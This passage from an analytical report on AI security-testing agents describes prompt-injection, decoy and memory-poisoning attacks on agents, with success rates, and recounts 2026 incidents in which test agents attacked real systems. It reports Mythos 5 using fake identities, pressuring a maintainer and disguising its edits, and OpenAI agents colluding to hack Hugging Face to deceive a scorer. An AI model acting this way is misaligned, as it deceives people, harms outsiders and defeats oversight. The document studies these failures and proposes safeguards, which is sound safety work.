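Milanov and Khlaaf believe that no change to the models can fix the problem, because language models can't reliably separate data from instructions. The attack's success on four models suggests a shared weakness but doesn't show that it is permanent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes found good reasons for suspicion, so a rule making the agent stop there would have prevented those takeovers. A person testing an unfamiliar project might also follow its documentation and run the same program. Part of the agent's mistake was trusting the project's own account of what was safe.

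Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update can't fix the problem, but he doesn't think the problem rules out using AI for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common arrangement in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it.

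The AI Now Institute similarly recommends against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems. Mahammadli thinks organisations can separate access to untrusted data from these powers and still have a useful agent, but the institute expects them to struggle and advises against using agents in critical infrastructure at all.

### How files differ from web replies

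Hostile web pages took over a testing agent in 91.4% of attempts in the CAI experiments, so files aren't necessarily more dangerous than web replies. But files are harder to handle safely in several ways.

A library can contain hundreds of files, and an agent may read many of them in one session, so an attacker can spread a deception across several files that each look harmless. In Friendly Fire, the documentation gave the agent a reason to run the program, and another file made the program look safe. A filter that checks one file at a time could miss the deception.

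Inspecting software often involves running it. A tester may need to build the project or run the project's own checks, so a request to run one of its scripts is normal. Some companies also update their libraries automatically and could have an agent inspect each new version. If someone had tampered with the library, the inspection would start the attack, possibly with nobody watching.

Some files can cause harm without misleading the model. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws involving the settings of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. These flaws could let a project received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four of them had no patch when the article appeared. An agent could be exposed to such flaws even if its model perfectly resisted planted text, although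 vendors can fix them with ordinary software patches.

Agents also tend to open files on machines that hold the operator's credentials. A coding agent often works on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, so a program it starts may be able to read private code and access keys. Running the agent in an isolated container helps less if the container also holds the keys. In December 2026, two security teams showed that a system being attacked by ARTEX, the framework used against decoys in the previous section, could run code inside the container that held ARTEX's credentials (The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026)).

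Real attackers have started writing text for the agents that inspect their files. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put such text in a malicious script. The group presumably wanted the mention of nuclear weapons to make a model refuse to continue. It aimed to disrupt the inspection, whereas Friendly Fire takes over the inspector's machine.

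### Writing on a target without owning it

In the CAI experiments, the researchers ran the hostile server, and Mantis relies on the network's owner to plant decoys. But in *Pwning AI Pentesters*, presented at the TROOPERS security conference in June, Vervier (2026) argued that an attacker doesn't need to control the server or the network.

Markus Vervier gives the example of a company that keeps its code in a public repository and has an agent test its application before every release. The agent looks for clues in the code, the documentation and the public discussions about the project. An attacker joins a discussion and mentions a fake login service that the attacker runs. The agent finds the comment, mistakes the service for part of the target and tries to log in with the credentials it received for the test. The attacker gets those credentials without contacting the agent or breaking into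 anything.

The abstract of the TROOPERS talk *Counteroffensive AI* (2026) explains why this is hard to prevent. Many applications redirect users to a separate service to log in, often at another company's address. An agent that never followed these redirects couldn't test anything behind the login page. Vervier argues that a list of approved services would miss custom and undocumented ones, and that asking a person each time would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent.

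This is a serious problem for a product that has to work on any website without preparation. It should be a smaller problem in a paid penetration test, because the client can usually list the application's login services in advance. Undocumented services would still be difficult.

Vervier says this attack isn't prompt injection, because the comment doesn't need to contain any instructions. It can give false information instead, as most of the techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* do. A filter that looks for planted commands would miss such a comment.

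Many more people can add content to a target than own it, and they can harm the client, since the stolen credentials may give access to the client's own systems. An attacker could also leave comments in thousands of projects and wait for agents to read them. To judge the danger, an operator therefore needs to know who else can add content to the client's systems, as well as whether the client is trustworthy.

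Attackers can also target coding agents through error reports. In an attack called Agentjacking, the security company Tenet planted a fake bug report in a service that developers use to collect errors. The attack worked 85% of the time when coding agents read the report, according to The Hacker News. Friendly Fire requires more access, because the attacker has to change the library's files. A dishonest maintainer or someone who had broken into the maintainer's account could do this.

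### Data leaks without any harmful code

An agent can also expose private data using only the actions it needs for its ordinary work. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a training page from PortSwigger, which makes web-testing tools, describes scanners that use a language model to decide what to test next. These scanners often run inside a company's network and log in with accounts that can access private pages. They also read customer comments and reviews.

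In one of PortSwigger's examples, a scanner reads a page that only administrators can see, as part of its normal work. It also reads a product review containing planted instructions and follows them, copying the private data into a public form. The attacker can then read the data on the website. A sandbox around the scanner's machine wouldn't prevent this, because no harmful code runs there and the scanner has to use the website.

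With the same access, an AI scanner could delete users, change account settings or request data from internal services that outsiders can't reach. PortSwigger compares this to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. A traditional scanner is less exposed because it looks for fixed patterns and doesn't interpret what a review means.

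PortSwigger recommends dedicated test accounts with only the permissions needed for the current test. It also says the application itself should enforce those limits, in case the model doesn't. Vervier similarly advises companies to use accounts created only for testing and to change the credentials straight afterwards. These measures limit the damage but may make the test less thorough, because an agent can't find weaknesses in administrators' pages that its account can't open.

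### Planted text that outlasts a session

Some agents keep a long-term memory of earlier work, which can carry planted text into a later job. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that without this memory, the text can affect only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the text and retrieves it later, it can affect that session too, with no further action by the attacker. Defenders can also intervene at both steps, by checking whether text looks dangerous before the agent saves it and by deciding how far to trust it, compared with other records, when the agent retrieves it.

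Only five of the 111 studies in the review that Markovic reported on are about persistence, the stage in which an intruder keeps access to a system. One of the five, the study of a web agent's memory mentioned earlier, appears to be *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* by Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026).

The test agents used simulated shopping, forum and classified-advertisement sites. In the first task, an agent viewed a page containing planted text, and a record of the task went into its memory. The agent had access to that record during a second, related task on another site. The attack succeeded if the agent then did something the user hadn't requested, such as adding a product to the shopping basket or posting a favourable review. Each model attempted about 280 pairs of tasks.

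The researchers tried three kinds of planted text. One applied only if the agent was having trouble, and they tested it both on normal sites and on sites where clicks failed and typed text came out garbled. The table gives the percentage of second tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Best of the three texts, normal site | "Difficulty" text, normal site | "Difficulty" text, faulty site |
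|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 3.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that agents become much more vulnerable when they struggle. GPT-5-mini did show a large increase, but the test wasn't designed to isolate the effect of struggling. The planted text applied only to an agent in difficulty, and agents were in difficulty far more often on the faulty sites. The researchers also raised the step limit from 15 to 37, which gave the agents more opportunities to follow the planted text.

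These rates don't include every way the attack could fail. To compare the models fairly, the researchers used prepared records that already contained the planted text, and paired tasks so that the record would be relevant. In real use, the chance of success in a later task would be

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved if saved) × P(followed if retrieved).

The experiment measured the last term. If an agent saved the text 80% of the time and retrieved it in half of the later tasks, the chance of success in one task at GPT-5.2's highest rate of 23.4% would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.234, or about 9%. But an agent can retrieve the same record repeatedly. If GPT-5.2 retrieved it in five tasks and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.766⁵, or about 74%.

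A user would probably notice nothing when the text entered the agent's memory. None of the four models the researchers checked followed the planted instructions in more than 0.71% of first tasks. Restricting an agent to the site it needs for each task wouldn't necessarily help, because by the second task it has a legitimate reason to use the other site.

Memory design also affects how vulnerable an agent is to planted instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares the agents Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes saves material more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model asks for it. Planted instructions carried over in both, but Hermes was much more vulnerable to the subtler attacks. The features that help an agent with long projects also make its memory easier to poison.

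None of this work tested a penetration-testing agent. But if a testing company's agent kept notes between clients, text from one client's system could influence the agent while it has access to the next client's network.

### Comparing the demonstrations

The table compares the main examples. Agents with quite different permissions can cause harm, and in most of the examples the attacker needs only an ordinary account or a web page.

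| Example | Who writes the content | What the agent may do | Human approval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Fire | A library's maintainer, or someone who tampers with it | Run commands on the user's machine | Only for commands the classifier flags | Repeated successes, no rate |
| TROOPERS | Anyone who can comment on the project | Log in with test credentials | None | Demonstration, no rate |
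| PortSwigger's scanner | Anyone who can post a review or comment | Read private pages and submit forms | None described | Explanation and examples, no rate |
| Memory poisoning | Anyone who can post on a site the agent visits | Act for the user on several sites | None in the test | Up to 32.5% in about 280 pairs of tasks |

Only the memory experiment gives both a success rate and the number of attempts. The 23.4% rate for GPT-5.2 has a sampling uncertainty of about 5 percentage points either way. The 85% reported for Agentjacking is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A single successful demonstration is very weak evidence of how often an attack works. Friendly Fire has stronger support because it worked repeatedly on four models, but an operator still can't tell whether it would succeed in most inspections or only a few.

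Both Claude Code and Codex have stricter modes in which a person approves each action. These modes might have stopped some of these attacks, but nobody measured how many. Milanov and Khlaaf expect tired or inexperienced users to approve the harmful program anyway. They cite research on people's tendency to trust automated systems, but they didn't test how people respond to Friendly Fire.

The other attacks would be harder for a reviewer to catch. Logging in and submitting forms are routine in a web test, so a reviewer would have to notice that an address was wrong or that a comment contained private data. With memory poisoning, the agent may save the text during an ordinary task, and the reviewer might see nothing unusual until a later session.

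## The July 2026 incidents: test agents acting on the live internet

In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed incidents in which agents taking security tests attacked real people and companies on the live internet while trying to complete their exercises. Unlike the takeovers and decoys in the last three sections, these incidents did not depend on anyone writing misleading text.

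### What happened at the UK AI Security Institute

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They had stopped every run of the evaluation within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*.

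The evaluation compared two cyber ranges in which seven models tried to find a protected piece of data. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long attempt to solve the exercise by getting malicious code into the open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

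The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them or their coding agents to run malicious code. It tried to plant prompt injections where other automated systems might pick them up. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

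AISI found no resulting harm, but the agents' actions had effects outside the test. Chaos Labs points out that the agents created real accounts and their code ran in a GitHub user's isolated environment and in automated systems built to process untrusted code. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do, so no agent had to break out of its sandbox to do any of this. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some misconfigured prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within its scope.

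### What the rates mean

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. The last column of the table shows exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Compatible true rates |
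|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Mythos 5 was probably more prone to this behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, at least on these exercises. If the 10 runs that went wrong had been spread at random across the two models' 78 runs, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only about 1.7% of the time.

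That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. One bad run could have made later bad runs more likely, so the intervals understate the uncertainty in the true rates.

None of these figures estimates how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The models aren't publicly available in the configurations AISI tested, and few users would give an agent a very difficult attack to carry out, along with open internet access and no instruction about outsiders. A paid penetration test comes closer to these conditions than most uses, but it should have a written scope. The 8% also covers a narrower range of behavior than the cheating counted in AISI's earlier study, which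 included attempts to look up a solution online.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber evaluations and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case of similar severity.

All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside supplier. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Seven runs went wrong, and each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

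| Model | Runs | How the agent came to leave the exercise | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Planned to reach its target through a public store of software packages | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
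| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one unrelated system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable and couldn't abort the task | Took control of another organisation's system and read one person's private information |

The 15 systems that installed the package apparently all belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages in isolation. The package store removed it within an hour.

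In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It has since revised that view, and now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Earlier in July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

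METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

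ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the specified weakness can't lead to the flag. The incidents began when agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything, but after reading the benchmark's published paper, they concluded that a scorer would read their records and reject those flags.

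OpenAI's version had no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them tried to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next morning they had reached private database records and code. They had also taken over computing environments belonging to a customer of a second company, Modal. Modal says its platform was not compromised, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI hadn't known the attack was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

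METR's account depends on what OpenAI was willing to share. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove details before publication. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

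The chosen dates also excluded earlier warnings. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that an OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet during training in May, seven weeks before the break-in.

### What the agents had to judge from their surroundings

No outside attacker wrote any of the text that misled these agents. In Anthropic's incidents, the most misleading statement was in the prompt, which agents have good reason to trust. The agents then had to work out from web addresses, security certificates and company names whether the systems they encountered were real and whether those systems were part of the exercise.

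The internal research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the live internet. It found evidence for both answers and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It then mistook unrelated machines near its lost target for exercises set for other competitors.

Opus 4.7 identified the website as a real company's, but treated it as in scope because of the matching name and the open connection. While attacking the site, it found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. One had an address that referred to capture-the-flag exercises, which could easily make a real website look like part of an exercise.

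Text left by other agents had a more direct effect in the other two cases. AISI's later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public. At OpenAI, the agents assigned one another work. One agent with a large budget directed hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that originated with it. Some agents recruited others and pressured them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks.

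METR thinks the agents may have treated these requests as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents, which could explain why they cooperated so readily. The messages were untrusted content and had the effect of a prompt injection, but they came from copies of the same models, which had much the same goal as the agents reading them.

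Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. At least one judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and decided not to take part, according to its reasoning, quoted in the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation*. Closely related agents could therefore respond differently to the same messages.

### Hard tasks, faulty set-ups and models that misbehave

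AISI attributes the behavior mainly to persistence on a hard task, which also fits the other incidents. The OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and two of Anthropic's models had lost their targets. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against the correct target before it found the real company.

Anthropic also tested this explanation by replaying the research model's run, changing only the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort eight times during its actual run, but the abort command didn't work.

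Some of AISI's agents left the scope even with full instructions, so persistence doesn't explain every case. In Anthropic's worst incident, Mythos 5 reached the real internet by its 30th action out of nearly 1,900 and decided on the malicious package by about the 70th. It had hardly had time to run out of legitimate options, although Anthropic isn't sure whether a similar attack inside the simulation was the intended solution.

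Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Better instructions might also have helped. In replays of the Opus 4.7 run, the model acted against the real company's website about 69% of the time. A notice on the site saying that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, most of it harmless reading, and an explicit ban from the operator reduced it to zero.

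However, instructions soon became less effective. Anthropic added a reminder to the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped after this reminder.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This result is worrying for penetration testing, where the scope usually appears once, at the start of a long job. The agents on Stanford's network kept to a written scope for hours, but they had plenty of permitted targets. Mythos 5 had already committed to a forbidden plan when the reminder arrived.

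A more charitable explanation is that the agents thought everything was a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated, and Anthropic had told it so in the prompt. Its training may have encouraged the idea, because many training tasks are simulated. In replays where Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that a system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original upload, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

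Several other results suggest that this belief was at least partly a convenient one. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model settled on the malicious package, this time with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before.

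AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated versions of AISI's own incident. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

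The belief also can't explain every case. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company, and the OpenAI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

In October, AISI (2026) named failures of alignment as a further cause of its incident, alongside the set-up and security. An aligned model, in this sense, reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. Anthropic identifies two such failures in its own incidents, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

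Training experiments are the best evidence for this explanation, because they change the model while keeping the task the same. Anthropic had developed exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later trained another version from the same midpoint in training, with more such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake, but says it hasn't found a single root cause.

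In another experiment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

These explanations are compatible. An impossible task and an open internet connection created the danger in most of the incidents, but models responded very differently to the same conditions. If an operator fixes only the configuration, the model may still ignore its limits when something else goes wrong.

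### Newer models

Anthropic has since tested eight models on simulated exercises that they can solve only by going out of scope. It counted how often each took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set of tests, on ordinary coding and data work, it counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
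|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was clearly an outlier in the security exercises. But the newest models did no better there than Opus 4.6, an older and less capable one, so the improvement since Mythos 5 may be mostly a return to normal. The sandbox results show a steadier improvement. (Anthropic's text names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but by its own figures that was Sonnet 4.6.)

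The absolute rates are probably too high, because a program simulating the environment actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models took severely harmful actions only after writing that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in these tests. A model that behaves badly only in simulations would be much less dangerous than these figures suggest, but Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is being tested.

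Conversely, a model might behave well because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic's training experiment is good evidence that training can help, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because it also took place in simulations that a model might have recognised.

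OpenAI's newer models haven't clearly improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, from September, reports that the model attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* states that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's covers many kinds of restriction and AISI's covers one kind of attack. AISI's finding is more relevant to choosing a model for penetration testing.

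## Safeguards proposed for testing agents

Newer models still take forbidden actions in simulations, so operators need safeguards that hold even when the model chooses badly. Researchers and AISI proposed several in 2026. Each addresses some of the ways a testing agent fails (misreading, manipulation and leaving the scope), but reduces realism, speed or coverage.

### Six categories of guardrail

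Dev and Nath sorted existing guardrails by the part of the system each one protects, and looked for gaps in 20 testing agents. The table gives their main reason for finding each category inadequate. The last column, added here, matches each category to the failure it mainly addresses.

| Guardrails | What they protect | Why they fall short for testing agents | Failure addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
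| Pre-training | The text a model first learns from | The agent's developer can't verify or change the model company's protections | Manipulation |
| Fine-tuning and alignment | Later training that shapes behaviour | The developer has to take these protections on trust too | Manipulation, leaving the scope |
| Inference-time | Text going into and out of the model | Filters against harmful requests conflict with authorised attacks, and misleading replies from the target build up | Manipulation |
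| Memory and knowledge | Saved notes and retrieved documents | Agents don't verify where stored material came from | Manipulation, misreading |
| Multi-agent coordination | Messages between agents | Agents don't check one another's roles, so one compromised agent can mislead the rest | Manipulation |
| Tool and execution | Commands and calls to outside services | A command's wording may not reveal whether it is safe to run | Manipulation, leaving the scope |

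Some memory guardrails rate how trustworthy a document is before the model reads it, and others check for unusual changes to stored notes. Some tool guardrails check each call before it runs, while others restrict the order and timing of calls. Coordination guardrails can use cryptography to prove which agent sent a message, but not that the message is sensible. The agents that recruited one another to attack Hugging Face were genuine participants, so their requests would have passed authentication.

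Dev and Nath inferred weak points from the published designs without running experiments, and they warn readers not to treat their ratings as measured attack success rates. Their assessment is also too uniform to help anyone choose a system, since it lists the same six reasons for all 11 multi-agent systems.

Some of those reasons do not match the systems they are applied to. Dev and Nath describe all 20 systems as inheriting protection from proprietary models, but they list two that can run on Llama 3, an open-weight model that a developer can inspect and retrain. They warn about ambiguous commands in Incalmo, although conventional programs write its commands. They also give CAI their highest exposure rating in every category. They define that rating as no reported protection, yet Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had described CAI's four layers of guardrails in 2025.

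The survey is more convincing on how guardrails work together. A check on stored memory doesn't stop a harmful command, and blocking the command leaves the memory that led to it unchanged. Dev and Nath therefore want a single framework that covers every stage from training data to tool call.

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of six checks wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate steps, independently of the others. The share of legitimate steps that fail at least one check is

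1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06,

or 6%, which would interrupt a 200-step test about 12 times.

### Permitted and forbidden commands that look alike

In a hypothetical test of a company's web server, an agent opens a settings file and finds a database password. The file lists two database servers whose addresses differ by one digit. The company owns one and has put it in scope. The other belongs to a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test. Logging in to the company's server is part of the job, but logging in to the supplier's could be a crime.

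This is the policy proximity problem. The two logins are almost identical, so a filter that checks only the wording of commands would have trouble distinguishing them. If it blocked both, the agent would miss a real weakness, and if it allowed both, the agent would attack the supplier.

Forbidden commands are also rare, so most of the commands that even an accurate filter blocked would be legitimate. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 commands, 10 of them out of scope, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would stop nine or ten forbidden commands and about 40 legitimate ones, so about four out of five blocked commands would be legitimate.

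An ordinary program can determine exactly whether a destination address is in scope by comparing it with the scope list. This check is most reliable when done in the network, where it applies to the actual connection rather than the text of the command. It guards against the agent leaving the scope for any reason, and it limits manipulation because a planted command that tries to send data to an unlisted machine will fail.

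Restricting the agent to a list of permitted targets somewhat reduces coverage and speed. If the client forgot to list a machine, or the application uses another company's login service, the agent has to stop until someone extends the list.

An address check doesn't limit what the agent does to a permitted machine. Repeated password guesses could lock staff out of their accounts even if every guess went to a permitted server. Dev and Nath want guardrails that also assess a command's purpose, context and likely effect before it runs, but they list this as an open research problem.

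### A record for every password

The review of 111 studies deals more closely with what an agent finds during a test. According to Markovic, the reviewers want five things recorded before an agent tries any password or other credential. The right-hand column shows the record for the example.

| What the record holds | Entry for the database password |
|---|---|
| Where it came from | Settings file on the web server, read on Tuesday at 10:14 |
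| Who owns it | The company's stock-control system |
| Where the agent may try it | The company's database server only |
| When it expires | Friday at 17:00, when the company next changes it |
| How the agent may check it | One login, without opening customer records |

The model shouldn't complete this record by itself, because it learned the owner's name from the settings file, and anyone able to write to that server could have put the name there. The scaffold can log the source automatically and take the permitted server from the scope list, but a person at the company may have to confirm the owner.

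Recording where each password came from mainly prevents misreading, because an agent that has lost track of a password's origin may try it on the wrong machine. It also helps keep the agent in scope. It does less against manipulation, although it makes it easier to check with the client whether a password is a planted decoy.

These records should reduce the mix-ups between machines, accounts and sessions that the reviewers found, but the evidence for this is indirect. The reviewers present their overall framework, the Autonomous Penetration Intelligence Stack, as a reference design and haven't tested it as a working system.

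Confirming an owner takes time, and a strict record also limits what the agent can test. People often reuse passwords, so a client may want to know whether the database password works anywhere else. An agent that may try it on only one server can't check this. The client could authorise that test separately, with a list of machines and a limit on attempts.

### Checking success without the acting model

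The reviewers also warn against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. In the example, the agent logs in and reports success. A separate program then queries the database for the connected account, which it returns only after a valid login, and compares the result with the record. If the query returns no valid result, the report should state that the file exposes a password but not claim that the password works.

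How much this helps depends on whether the check makes the same mistakes as the agent. The share of reported successes that are false and still get past the check is

P(false success) × P(check misses it).

A check on an agent's claimed successes should use different evidence from the agent, because a second module or model can repeat the first one's mistake, as probably happened with ARTEMIS's failed login. If 20% of the claimed successes are false and the check misses 10% of those, false successes making up 2% of all claims still reach the report. That share rises to 10% if the check is another copy of the same model and misses half of them because it misreads the same replies.

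Independent checking has better experimental support than the credential record. The practice-network study described earlier found few false reports once it used automatic checks and votes among several models. However, it covered only one kind of network and did not test the checks and the votes separately.

The extra requests take time and put more load on a live system. Some weaknesses can't be tested safely, for instance because exploiting them would crash a service, so the agent can only report them as unconfirmed. The safeguard also addresses only misreading, since proof that a login worked doesn't establish that the agent had permission to try it.

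### Undoing changes and measuring disruption

A testing agent may alter the client's system. The reviewers want it to restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy it changed, and want evaluators to measure how well it does so. The agent in the example only has to close its database session. It should leave the database's log entries alone, because the client may need them to tell the test apart from a real intrusion. If it had created a test account, it would have to delete the account, and a separate program should confirm the deletion.

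Restoring a system limits the harm from all three failures but doesn't prevent them, and it can't reverse an outage or retrieve data that has left the network. AISI's July incident is still a good argument for it, because later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained. The main drawback is the time it takes, since the scaffold must record the original state before each change. The clean-up may also interrupt a service.

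Markovic reports that the reviewers want evaluators to track disruption, including the risk of locked accounts and interrupted services, and the signals that the defenders' security tools pick up. If an experiment tests response times, it should also measure how quickly the defenders reacted. A success rate alone would score two agents equally if both got into the database, even if one used a single login and the other locked out 30 employees first, which would be worse for the client.

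### What AISI changed after its incident

In August, AISI promised live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and a review of how it designs its evaluations. In its 1 October update, it reported that it had made all three changes.

AISI already used narrow network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is building controls into the ranges that allow only specific connections.

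Network limits are the most direct safeguard against an agent leaving the scope of its test, since the July incidents at AISI and Anthropic depended on open connections. In the password example, a network limit would keep the agent from reaching the supplier's server even if the credential record wrongly listed that server as permitted.

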